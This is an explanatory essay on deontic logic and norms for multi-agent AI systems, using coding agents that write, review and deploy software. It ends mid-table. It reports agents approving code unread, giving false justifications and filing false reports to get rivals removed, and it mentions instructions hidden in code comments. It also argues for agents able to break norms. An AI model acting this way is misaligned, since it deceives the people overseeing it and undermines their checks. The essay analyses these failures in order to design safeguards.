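# Specifying the duties of AI agents so that a system stays safe when one of them fails

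## Duties, violations and what should follow them

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, called agents, that pursue goals with some independence in a shared environment. Its designers usually divide the task by giving each agent duties, and they have to plan for agents that fail to carry them out. Two fields were working on that problem long before language models could act as agents. Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from them. Research on normative multi-agent systems builds ideas from deontic logic, law and sociology into groups of programs. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, define such a system as one with explicit norms that the agents can decide whether to follow. They also repeat Meyer and Wieringa's 1993 complaint that designers often just ruled out illegal behaviour in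 their specifications, without specifying what should happen if it occurred anyway.

### Three agents and a software change

In this invented example, three agents look after a company's software. One writes each change, another reviews it, and a third deploys it, or puts it into service. The reviewer approves one change two seconds after receiving it, without reading it. The deployer can see this in the log. What should the deployer do now?

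The company has given the agents these duties:

- The writer ought to produce a change that does what the task requires.
- The reviewer ought to read the change and approve it if it is sound.
- The deployer ought to put the reviewed change into service.

This list doesn't settle what the deployer should do when a change has been approved but not reviewed. If the deployer's duty is to deploy whatever carries an approval, it must ship unread code, which the company employs a reviewer to prevent. If its duty is to deploy only what the reviewer has read, it must hold the change back indefinitely, because no agent has a duty to get the change read or to report that the review never took place.

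The failure is realistic. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for handing review over to agents, concedes that an unsure human reviewer will typically speak up, whereas a language model may silently approve, and that a reviewer from the same model family as the writer may share the writer's blind spots. People cannot read everything themselves, because agents already produce more code than anyone can check line by line, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026).

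### Obligations, norms and violations

An obligation, or duty, is what an agent ought to do or bring about in a given situation. For example, the reviewer ought to read this change. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, such as the writer's obligation not to approve its own work. An action is permitted if it is not prohibited, so the deployer may deploy in the morning or in the evening if no duty sets the time.

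A norm is more general than any of these. "Whenever a writer submits a change, the reviewer ought to read it" is a norm that creates an obligation for the reviewer each time a change comes in. A violation is a state of affairs in which an obligation in force is not met. It requires neither bad intent nor a bad outcome. A reviewer that doesn't read a change has violated its obligation even if the change is flawless.

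The duties on the company's list are all primary obligations, which state what each agent ought to do before anything has gone wrong. A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force because another obligation has been violated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a person who ought to keep a promise to help a friend on Friday and, if they do not, ought to apologise on Saturday. In that example the person who breaks the promise also owes the apology, but in a group the fallback duty often falls to someone who did nothing wrong. The company's list lacks duties of this kind, such as "If the reviewer approves without reading, the deployer ought to hold the change and send it to another reviewer."

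In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose writing duties of this kind for teams of coding agents. In their notation, C(x, y, r, u) means that agent x commits to agent y that u will hold once r holds. For example, a testing agent might commit to a coding agent that test results will be available once the coding agent has submitted a change. If the testing agent breaks that commitment, the violation triggers a new one, such as reassigning the work or passing it to a human reviewer. They have built the core of the individual agents but have not yet implemented or tested the norms between agents. Whether a fallback starts also depends on how the commitment is worded. If the reviewer in the illustration had committed only to making an approval available, it would have met that commitment in two seconds,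 and no fallback would have started.

Logicians make "ought" precise using possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could go. If everything in the illustration is fixed except whether the reviewer reads and whether the deployer deploys, there are four worlds. A world is ideal if everything that ought to happen there does happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* presents the standard account, on which something is obligatory if it is true in all the ideal worlds (the encyclopedia calls them "acceptable"), permissible if it is true in at least one, and impermissible if it is true in none. The only ideal world of the four is the one in which the reviewer reads and the deployer deploys.

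When nobody has read the code, the ideal world is out of reach. An account that derives duties from what happens in the ideal world still implies that the deployer ought to deploy, which would be good advice if somebody had read the code. The deployer needs to compare its two remaining options, shipping unread code and holding it back, but this account ranks them equally because neither is ideal. Adding a fallback duty is also harder than it looks. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the simplest logic of duty cannot properly express even four everyday sentences about a duty and its breach.

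### Regimentation and enforcement

Designers could instead try to build the system so that the reviewer cannot skip the reading. Researchers call making a forbidden action impossible "regimentation". Enforcement leaves the action possible but forbids it and provides a response for when it happens. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) calls this second option "regulation" and credits the distinction to Jones and Sergot. According to the paper, designers can regiment what happens inside the computer system, for example by preventing a bank account from going below zero. They can only regulate what happens outside it, such as a customer writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

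In the illustration, parts of the reviewer's duty fall on each side of that boundary. A deployment tool can easily refuse any change without an approval, and it could also reject approvals from a reviewer that never opened the file. But the company wants the reviewer to examine the file carefully, and it is much harder to see how a tool could guarantee that.

Regimentation has drawbacks even where it is available. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, report the common view that it makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient, though they remark that such assumptions are rarely studied formally. They also describe an intermediate option, the "retarded precondition", in which the system allows an action, checks afterwards whether it met the condition, and undoes it if it did not. Databases handle conflicting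 updates this way. The deployer could also release the change and roll it back if a late review finds a fault, but this helps only when the harm can be undone.

Designers of new systems face the same choice. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that run buildings and their energy supply, treats it as a decision about the architecture of the whole system. Existing software checks a building's design against regulations once, before construction, but agents that make decisions every day need to be checked continuously.

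Some agent will eventually violate any duty that designers cannot regiment. *Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) describes three kinds of violation. Some are accidental, as when a message fails and an agent never learns of the rule. Others occur because breaking a norm suits the agent's interests. The third kind comes from agents the paper calls "deliberately irrational", or perhaps more plainly malicious, such as a computer virus. The reviewer's two-second approval could have any of these causes. The file may never have loaded, the company may reward approvals per hour, or an attacker may have hidden an instruction to approve in a code comment, a danger that *The End of Code Review* discusses at some length.

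The usual remedies are to make compliance benefit the agent and to punish violations. Ågotnes and colleagues expect neither to be enough. For some objectives, no set of norms makes compliance every agent's best choice, and incentives have little effect on an agent that does not act rationally. Punishment requires somebody to notice the violation and have power over the violator, which is hard to ensure on an open network that crosses national borders.

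Bad agents can also misuse the power to punish. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) had language-model agents compete in three simulated settings: social media marketing, rival chatbot services and a shared fishery. In one set of runs, half the agents were models that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code unrelated to the settings. All the agents were instructed to follow the norms and could report one another, and a single report permanently removed the accused. The fine-tuned models broke the norms much more often than the others. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed false reports against competitors, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest, since a rival that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone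 else.

A better mechanism scored each agent's reliability over time and gave increasing penalties for repeated false reports. It wrongly removed good agents half as often while removing bad ones at the same rate. The test was harsh because half the agents were bad by design, so these rates should not be expected on real platforms. Still, the fine-tuned models worked out how to abuse the reporting system without any training in doing so.

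### Norms that should stay breakable

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that designers should want agents to be able to violate norms, rather than just tolerate the possibility. Designers can write constraints that fit every situation only in a small, controlled environment. Elsewhere, following a norm will sometimes be wrong, and an agent that cannot break the norm will follow it anyway. The paper's example is a robot guide dog whose norm is to obey its owner. If the owner tells it to go forward on a green pedestrian light while a car is running the red light, the dog should disobey.

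They define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm and sort it into four kinds. Each calls for a different response from the "institution", their term for the body or program that monitors the norms.

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Sanction, and a look at whether monitoring should improve |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Record of the breach, with the sanction waived or reduced |
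| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to get the ban changed | Sanction, and a record for those who review the norms |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to flaunt being able to afford the fines | Sanction, and exclusion from the reform process |

The scheme separates the norms from the enforcement policy. When the institution does not penalize the taxi for speeding in an emergency, the speed limit does not change and the violation stays on record. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for anyone writing duties, because the norm can stay short and whoever later has to explain an accident can find out what each agent did.

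The case for breakable norms shows convincingly that fixed rules will sometimes be wrong, but it is weaker on whether agents can tell when. Letting agents break norms makes a system safer only if their judgment about when to break them is more reliable than the rule, and how often it would be is an empirical question. Slavkovik and colleagues ran no experiment, arguing that a toy system would have taught them no more than conceptual analysis. An agent may break a norm for a good reason, as the guide dog does when it has seen the car, but it may also do so badly, as a reviewer does when it decides a change is too trivial to read.

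The sorting also depends on the reasons that agents give. The institution's minimum standard for a valid reason is that it is relevant, fits the agent's account of events, and conflicts with no reliable evidence. A language model can produce a reason that meets this standard for almost anything. For example, an agent could falsely say "The change only touched comments", and the institution would accept it until somebody checked the file. The paper also assumes a single set of norms and, as it acknowledges, an institution that makes no mistakes. It leaves systems with several types of agent and several jurisdictions to future work.

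A companion position paper, *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses the worry about bad exceptions. It requires a machine that refuses a command to justify the refusal, and in many cases it lets a person override the machine. A user may override an objection that an action is illegal or unethical, provided they understand the violation and accept liability, but may not override an objection that the action endangers other people nearby. If an operator orders the deployer to ship the unread change, whether the operator prevails depends on whether the deployer objects that the change endangers others or that it breaks company rules, so somebody has to be able to check the objection.

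A mixed policy seems sensible for the illustration. Nobody can recover deleted customer records without a backup, so the company does well to make unapproved deletion impossible in that case. For a change that the company can roll back, a breakable norm is probably better. Suppose a fault is leaking customer data at night, the repair is ready, and no reviewer responds. A deployer that cannot act without approval would have to let the leak continue.

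### What a skipped review leaves to settle

Every response in the table above concerns the agent that broke the norm. Whether the institution fines, excuses or audits the reviewer, the deployer still has an unread change and no instructions. The remaining agents need their own contrary-to-duty obligations to hold the change, find another reviewer and tell a person, in some order.

An agent can violate a duty without preventing the system from meeting its objective. If the company's objective is that no faulty code goes into service, a skipped review defeats it only when the change has a fault and the deployer ships it. Ågotnes and colleagues study how far a set of norms stays effective when some agents ignore it, without considering anyone's motives. A system's resilience is the largest number of norm-breaking agents it can withstand, no matter which agents they are.

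After a failure, somebody has to answer for it, which means explaining their conduct to someone who may judge it and demand a remedy. Suppose one agent writes a change, a second reviews it, a third deploys it, and the service goes down. The writer made the mistake, the reviewer approved the change too readily, and the deployer had seen the log, so too many agents could be held responsible. In other cases, no agent had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did, which researchers call a responsibility gap.

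The answers can differ. If the unread change turns out to be flawless, the company has met its objective, but the reviewer must still explain why it didn't read the change. A deployer may also fulfil its fallback duty by sending the change to a second reviewer and waiting for a proper reading, yet the service may still fail because both reviewers run on the same model and miss the same fault.

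## Chisholm's four sentences: why a simple logic of duty breaks down

The deployer's missing fallback duty is easy to write in English but much harder to write in the simplest formal logic of duty. Chisholm's four sentences from 1963 show why. They concern a man, whom later authors call Jones, and his neighbours:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
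3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The story is ordinary. A helper should say he is coming, and someone who is staying at home shouldn't say he is on his way. Logicians widely agree that the four sentences are consistent and that none follows from the others. A formal version should preserve both features, particularly if a program will reason with it. A program can derive anything from inconsistent duties, and a duty that follows from the other sentences adds nothing to them.

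### The contradiction

Standard deontic logic adds a symbol O, read "it ought to be that", to the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if". Op holds when p is true in every ideal world. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give its two axioms:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
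- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The arrow is the "material conditional", which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Let h stand for "Jones helps" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most natural translation then leads to a contradiction in a few steps.

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oh | He ought to help |
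| 2 | O(h → t) | It ought to be that if he helps, he tells |
| 3 | ¬h → O¬t | If he does not help, he ought not to tell |
| 4 | ¬h | He does not help |
| 5 | O(h → t) → (Oh → Ot) | Axiom K |
| 6 | Oh → Ot | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | Ot | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O¬t | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | Ot ∧ O¬t | Lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) | Axiom D |

Some philosophers doubt axiom D because they think genuine moral dilemmas exist, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that dropping it makes things worse. Line 9 still follows, and from it the logic derives that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. No world contains both telling and not telling, so no world is ideal, and every statement is trivially true in all ideal worlds. Logicians call this deontic explosion, and a deployer that reasoned this way could derive a duty to delete the customer database.

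### Moving the "ought"

Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, check whether a different translation of the sentences would avoid the problem, and find that none of the four candidates works. There are four because the O can govern a whole conditional or only its second half, and there are two conditionals.

| "If he goes, he ought to tell" | "If he does not go, he ought not to tell" | Result |
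|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | Contradiction |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | The rule about telling follows from "He does not go" |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | The rule about not telling follows from "He ought to go" |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Both rules follow from the other two sentences |

The problem is that a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Since Jones does not go, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is true, but so is "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". Putting the O in front of the whole conditional has a similar effect. Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he robs them" is true in all of them. It would be useless for a company to write its fallback duty as "it ought to be that if the reviewer doesn't read the change, the deployer holds it", because the same logic would also yield that sentence with "ships" in place of "holds".

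Pigozzi and van der Torre consider giving each conditional the stronger reading "necessarily, if", which makes the four sentences consistent and independent. But Jones then has a duty to help and a duty not to tell, and the logic combines them, so in the ideal worlds he helps his neighbours without telling them he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same "pragmatic oddity" in an example where it follows that you ought both to keep a promise to a friend and to apologise for breaking it.

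*Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint Croix and Thomason, 2014) derives the odd conclusion without using a conditional. Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he will not go, so he ought to tell them that he isn't coming. Standard deontic logic then implies that he ought to both help them and tell them that he isn't coming. A better account of conditionals can therefore be only part of the solution.

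### Two agents, or two times

In the cases that matter for a group, one agent fails and another has to respond. Pigozzi and van der Torre restate the puzzle for two agents, i and j:

1. Agent i ought to do p.
2. If i does not do p, j ought to sanction i.
3. If i does p, j ought not to sanction i.
4. Agent i does not do p.

A logic that treats all these duties alike can reach the same contradiction as before. In the ideal worlds, i complies and is not punished, so j ought not to sanction i. But i has not actually complied, so j also ought to sanction i. Both duties fall on j, even though j has done nothing wrong.

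Naming the agents in the formulas seems to fix this. Oᵢ stands for i's duties and Oⱼ for j's, and axiom K combines only duties of the same agent. The duty not to sanction came from combining "i ought to do p" with "it ought to be that if i does p, j does not sanction". The first duty now belongs to i and the second to j, so K can no longer combine them, and only j's duty to sanction remains.

Stating when each duty applies can also remove the contradiction. In Loewer and Belzer's version, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and, if she buys it, to call and say she is coming. Until the last moment for buying the ticket, she ought to buy it and call. Once that moment has passed without her buying it, she ought not to call. The two duties about calling are consistent because they apply at different times.

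Pigozzi and van der Torre say only that this makes the paradox disappear "in a way", and they have good reason to be cautious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* points out that Jones would probably telephone before setting out, so the duty about telling does not wait until the duty to help has lapsed. The puzzle is also just as hard in examples that have neither agents nor a sequence of events. In one, there is a dog at a holiday cottage whose rules say that there ought to be no dog, that there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and that there ought to be no sign if there isn't.

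An account on which duties expire as soon as nobody can fulfil them can also remove duties that should stand. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) distinguishes two uses of "ought", one for stating rules and one for judging what to do. Suppose Jones has missed the last train. If helping was merely the best way to spend his weekend, it is no longer true that he ought to go. But if he is a firefighter and helping is his job, Won argues, the duty stands and he has violated it, even though he ought not to say he is coming. An account on which duties expire treats the two cases alike. In a team of agents, it would also cancel the reviewer's duty to read a change once the change had been released unread, and with it the grounds for asking the reviewer to explain.

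Separate symbols for each agent also have a drawback, because they prevent j from concluding anything from what i ought to do. That is too strict if j may sometimes count on i. A later section covers whether it may.

### Ranking the worlds

Standard deontic logic only sorts worlds into ideal and not ideal. In the 1960s logicians borrowed an idea from the theory of rational choice and began to rank worlds from better to worse. The ranking supports a new kind of obligation, called dyadic because it takes two sentences. O(q/p) reads "q ought to be the case, given p", and is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. The plain Op means that p holds in the best worlds overall.

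Jones's story needs only four worlds, which Pigozzi and van der Torre's ranking, applied to this example, puts in the following order.

| Rank | Does Jones help? | Does he say he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes |

All four sentences can now be true together:

- Oh is true because Jones helps in world 1, the best of all.
- O(t/h) is true because he helps in worlds 1 and 2, and in the better of these he says he is coming.
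- O(¬t/¬h) is true because he stays at home in worlds 3 and 4, and in the better of these he doesn't say he is coming.
- ¬h is true if the actual world is 3 or 4, which the ranking leaves open.

The sentences are also independent. Swapping worlds 1 and 2 makes only the rule about telling false, and swapping worlds 3 and 4 makes only the rule about not telling false. Moving world 3 to the top removes only the duty to help.

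This helps the deployer. With only ideal and non-ideal worlds, shipping unread code and holding it back came out equally bad. A ranking can put holding it back above shipping it, which makes holding it back obligatory given that nobody has read the code. The ranking can also have as many levels as the designers like, for cases where the fallback fails too. But someone still has to supply the ranking, and the logic provides no way to check whether it orders the bad outcomes sensibly.

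### From a conditional duty to an actual one

Jones needs to know what he ought to do, given that he is not going. To find out, he has to turn a conditional duty into an unconditional one, which logicians call detachment. There are two rules for doing it:

- Factual detachment: from O(q/p) and p, infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from O(q/p) and Op, infer Oq.

Factual detachment starts from what Jones does, so since he is not going, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. Deontic detachment starts instead from what he ought to do, and since he ought to go, he ought to tell them. Loewer and Belzer note that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both rules. Willer's *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts* describes the need to choose between them as the received wisdom about Chisholm's paradox.

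The ranking of worlds supports deontic detachment. In the best world Jones says he is coming, so Ot is true, even while he sits at home. The ranking makes the four sentences consistent, but it wrongly implies that Jones ought to say he is coming when he is not. Won reasonably calls this result deeply unsatisfactory.

Unrestricted factual detachment has a different problem. It can give someone a duty to do something terrible just because he is going to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a well-known example in which, if Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If Doe is going to kill her, although he could easily refrain, factual detachment gives him a duty to kill her gently.

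A common compromise allows factual detachment only once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it any more. Doe can still refrain from killing, so he has no duty to kill gently. Once Jones can no longer go, he ought not to say he is coming. Loewer and Belzer build this into a full system by ranking whole histories, where a history is one complete course of events over time. Some of the best histories are possible at the start, but events and people's choices gradually rule them out. At every moment, the actual obligation is to bring about one of the best histories still possible.

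Loewer and Belzer add the condition that detachment is safe only if the known facts are "ethically sufficient", meaning that no further fact could change the answer. A conditional duty and a settled fact are not enough to establish what someone should do. In the *Riggs* case, for example, a man murdered his grandfather, who had left him money in a valid will. A valid will is normally a reason to pay the heir, but the court ruled that nobody should profit from his own wrongdoing. With the sufficiency condition, Loewer and Belzer can allow both kinds of detachment, each tied to a particular time. The condition would matter to anyone who writes duties for machines, because an agent would rarely know that it had all the relevant facts.

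In their system, not buying the ticket also becomes obligatory once Arabella can no longer buy it, since she doesn't buy it in any history that is still possible. They defend this odd result for someone deciding what to do next. For judging what has already happened, they suggest a second "ought", evaluated at an earlier moment when she could still buy the ticket. A team of agents would need both, the first to guide the deployer and the second to assess the reviewer.

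Another proposal avoids the conflict by keeping the ideal duties together. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe logics in which we can derive that Jones ought both to help and to tell, and also that he ought not to tell, but never a separate duty to tell. These logics give up the principle that whoever ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

### Ideal and actual obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones use two kinds of unconditional obligation. They write all conditional duties in the same form and make the difference between primary and secondary duties depend on the facts. Labelling each duty "primary" or "secondary" would not be enough, because the right label depends on what other duties are in the list. If nobody had a duty to help, "do not say you are coming if you are not" would be an ordinary primary duty.

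They use two notions of what is fixed. Something may be fixed given what the people involved have decided, or it may be fixed whatever they decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the resulting rules:

- B is actually obligatory if O(B/A) holds, A is fixed given what people have decided, and B and its opposite are both still open given those decisions.
- B is ideally obligatory if O(B/A) holds, A is fixed whatever anyone decides, and B and its opposite would both be open under some decision.

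Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home but has not yet called his neighbours. Given his decision, he will not go, so he actually ought not to tell them he is coming. He could have gone if he had decided differently, so ideally he ought to help them and tell them he is coming. These two kinds of obligation don't contradict each other, and the logic can still record that he has violated a duty. The approach also covers examples without agents or times, and it avoids the pragmatic oddity.

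The encyclopedia's main objection is that Jones is excused too easily. If actual obligations are the ones that should guide him, then just by deciding to stay at home, he replaces his duty to help his neighbours with a duty not to tell them he is coming. But as long as he can still change his mind, he ought to go.

The objection seems much weaker when the decision is somebody else's. If the reviewer has decided not to read a change and the deployer cannot make it read the change, the deployer should treat that decision as fixed and respond to it, but the reviewer should not treat its own decision that way. A version for several agents would therefore need to specify whose decisions count as fixed for whom, which a single notion of "what the agents have decided" does not do.

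### An exam grade that ought to be a C

Carmo and Jones revised their system several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that a weak form of deontic explosion remains in the latest version. In this system a context is a set of outcomes that are still possible, and the axioms govern which duties hold in which context. The proof uses three of them:

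- Whether a duty holds in a context depends only on the outcomes in that context.
- A duty that holds in two contexts also holds in the two combined.
- A duty that holds in a context also holds in any narrower one in which it can still be met.

Each sounds harmless. Now suppose a student called James takes an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst.

| Step | Given that the grade is | It ought to be | Reason |
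|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | A | Assumption |
| 2 | C or D | C | Assumption |
| 3 | A or B | A or C | Step 1; C cannot occur here, so adding it changes nothing |
| 4 | C or D | A or C | Step 2; A cannot occur here |
| 5 | A, B, C or D | A or C | Steps 3 and 4, with the two contexts combined |
| 6 | B, C or D | A or C | Step 5, in a narrower context |
| 7 | B, C or D | C | Step 6; A cannot occur here |

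So if James misses an A but still gets a B, C or D, he ought to get a C, even though a B is available. The explosion is weak because it does not make everything obligatory, but it affects the very cases that a fallback duty should cover. In the software example, let A be shipping a change that somebody has read, B sending the change to a second reviewer, C holding it and telling nobody, and D shipping it unread. The same seven steps show that when nobody has read the change, the deployer ought to hold it and tell nobody.

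A ranking of worlds blocks the argument at step 6. When all four grades are possible, the best is an A, so "A or C" is obligatory. When only B, C and D remain, the best is a B, so "A or C" is no longer obligatory, even though James could still satisfy it with a C. Under the axiom about narrower contexts, a duty still holds whenever it can be fulfilled, which is wrong when the good way of fulfilling it is no longer possible.

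Kjos-Hanssen also examines the strongest version of the 1997 system and shows that, apart from two trivial cases, every finite model has a single forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid that world. Chisholm's story does not fit, because a duty to help rules out two of the four worlds, the two in which Jones does not help, whether or not he says he is coming. The computer proof checker Lean has verified all these results.

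A logic of fallback duties is still possible. Kjos-Hanssen constructs simple models of a duty and its fallback that drop some of the axioms. One keeps the rule about narrower contexts and drops the rule about combining them. The other does the reverse and behaves much like a ranking of worlds. This second model looks like the better choice for designers, given what happened to the exam grades.

### Several problems in one

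After half a century of attempts to solve Chisholm's paradox, Saint Croix and Thomason concluded that it has no single solution because it combines at least three problems: what "ought" means in different contexts, how "ought" combines with "if", and how general rules differ from statements about a particular case.

They test their intuitions on a card game, where what a player ought to do is clearer than in moral examples. A queen lies on the left and a two on the right, and Jones chooses twice. He wins $500 if he chooses the queen both times, nothing if he chooses it only the first time, $250 if he chooses it only the second time, and $350 if he never chooses it. At the start he ought to choose the queen. If he chooses the two by mistake, he can then win $250 with the queen or $350 with the two, so he ought to choose the two again.

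On the second turn, an onlooker thinking of the $500 might still say, "He ought to be choosing left right now." That is true given the options Jones would have had without the mistake, while "He ought to choose right" is true given the options he has. Saint Croix and Thomason argue that every "ought" depends on a set of options that the speaker treats as open, and that no single set makes both statements true. Chisholm's sentences sound fine one after another because listeners silently change the set as they go. Saint Croix and Thomason accept a qualified form of factual detachment, in which learning that Jones is not going removes the options in which he goes.

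General rules need different treatment because they allow exceptions. "If you get a bill from the carpet cleaner, you ought to pay it" is a good rule even though you ought not to pay if nobody cleaned the carpet. Saint Croix and Thomason read such a rule as a statement about what normally ought to happen. On their reading, a duty in a particular case follows from the rule unless something defeats it. They admit that linguists have no agreed account of how such statements work. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025) offer a newer theory of "if" and "ought" that also covers Chisholm's sentences.

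People may change the set of options without noticing, but a program needs instructions for doing so. A company that tells its deployer "if nobody has read the change, hold it and find another reviewer" should also specify when the original review stops being an option. It might set a deadline, or count the review as skipped once the log shows an approval without a reading. Even then, the deployer can act only on the information it has. Saint Croix and Thomason observe that, in the card game, it is natural to say that Jones ought to choose the queen even when the cards lie face down. In the same sense, a deployer ought to hold an unread change even if the log wrongly shows that the reviewer read it, but no fallback duty will make it do so.

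## The cottage fence: writing fallback duties in order

A fallback duty can go unmet too, so a specification may need another fallback behind it. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who devised the holiday cottage with the dog, also gave it rules about fences in 1996. Pigozzi and van der Torre use this version:

1. There ought to be no fence around the cottage.
2. If there is a fence, it ought to be white.
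3. If the cottage is close to a cliff, there ought to be a fence.

A longer version adds that a fence that isn't white ought to be black, and the list of fallbacks could continue. Away from the cliff, the best outcome is no fence, then a white fence, then a black one, then a fence of any other colour.

The cottage owner can still take the fence down, whereas a killing, however gentle, cannot be undone. Pigozzi and van der Torre therefore rank actions as well as outcomes: the owner should remove the fence, failing that paint it white, and failing that paint it black. They also suggest limiting duties to what an agent controls, so preferring sunshine to rain does not create a duty to make the sun shine.

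### Violation or exception

Rule 2 applies once rule 1 has been violated, while rule 3 is an exception to rule 1, although both have narrower conditions than rule 1 and seem to allow a fence that it forbids. An owner with a white fence in the middle of the village has violated rule 1 and then done the next best thing, and taking the fence down would correct the violation. An owner with a white fence beside the cliff has violated nothing, and taking that fence down would be a violation.

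Rule 2 is a fallback because it applies when there is a fence, which rule 1 forbids. Rule 3 applies when the cottage is near a cliff, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so it is not a fallback.

Programs that reason with exceptions often apply the more specific rule when two rules conflict. For example, the rule that penguins don't fly overrides the rule that birds fly. This method handles the clifftop exception correctly but fails for fences in the village. "If there is a fence" is more specific than no condition at all, so rule 2 would override rule 1 and make a white fence in the village legal. Rule 1 would then forbid only fences of other colours. Reading rule 3 as a fallback would be the opposite mistake, because it would put the clifftop owner in the wrong for building a fence that the rules require.

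The software company could easily make either mistake. Suppose it waives review for urgent repairs that a manager has authorised. These repairs reach the deployer unread, but so do changes that the reviewer skipped. If one rule covers all unread changes, the deployer will either hold up an urgent repair or ship a change that the reviewer should have read. The log therefore has to record both that nobody read a change and why.

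"Exception" here means a case where the rule does not apply, so the clifftop owner breaks no rule. Slavkovik and colleagues' table of disobedience uses the word more loosely. In their example, a taxi with a sick passenger breaks the speed limit and the institution waives the penalty.

Whether a duty is a fallback can also depend on the circumstances. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) imagine a town of cat lovers that forbids dogs. A house with a dog ought to have a fence, a house without one ought not to, and any fence ought to be white. They argue that the rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty obligation because having a fence violates a prohibition. That is true only of a house without a dog. A house with a dog ought to have a fence, so there the colour rule just describes how to build it properly.

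### Chains of repair

In 2006 Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo published a logic in which a single norm can contain a whole sequence of fallbacks. They write it with the symbol ⊗, which means roughly "failing that". The longer version of the fence rules becomes:

no fence ⊗ white fence ⊗ black fence

The first duty in the chain applies from the start. Each later one comes into force only when the duty before it was in force and has been violated.

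| Fence | Duties in force | Duties violated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No fence | None | Full compliance |
| White | No fence, white | No fence | Violation, repaired |
| Black | No fence, white, black | No fence, white | Violation, repaired at the second attempt |
| Red | No fence, white, black | All three | Violation, not repaired |

The logic can also build chains from separate rules. From "there ought to be no fence" and "if there is a fence, it ought to be white", it derives the chain "no fence ⊗ white fence". This is useful when a long document states a duty and its remedy far apart. Calegari and colleagues mention commercial contracts, where a supplier that delivers late or not at all may have to inform the customer, replace defective goods, compensate for the damage or pay a penalty.

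Later versions handle the cliff by adding priorities between rules. The cliff rule overrides the rule that contains the chain, so the duty to have no fence never comes into force there. The owner therefore cannot violate that duty, and the chain's second link never applies.

A drafter could easily miss that if only the chain requires a white fence, that requirement lapses at the cliff with the rest of the chain, and the clifftop owner may paint the fence red. A village that wants all its fences white needs a separate rule for colour. Similarly, if the company's only instruction to tell a person about an unread change is the last link of a chain about skipped reviews, nobody has to be told about an authorised emergency repair.

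A chain for the deployer might be "the first reviewer reads the change ⊗ a second reviewer reads it ⊗ the deployer holds it and tells a person". This records the order of repair compactly, but each link needs a deadline or another test of failure, and each link here is a different agent's duty.

### Keeping the norms that fit the facts

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, starts from the idea that norms are neither true nor false. "Leave the room" can be obeyed or ignored, but it doesn't describe anything. The logic therefore keeps norms apart from statements of fact and writes each norm as a pair, with the condition first and the required result second. With f for "there is a fence", w for "the fence is white" and c for "the cottage is close to a cliff", the rules are:

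- (⊤, ¬f), where ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds
- (f, w)
- (c, f)

The simplest version takes the facts as input. The logic finds every norm whose condition follows from the facts, collects the results those norms require, and adds whatever follows logically from them. For a village cottage with a fence, the output is "no fence" and "the fence is white". The first contradicts the fact that there is a fence.

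To deal with this, the logic uses the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. There may be several such sets, and something counts as obligatory only if all of them yield it. The method gives these results for the fence.

| Known facts | Largest consistent sets of norms | What ought to be the case |
|---|---|---|
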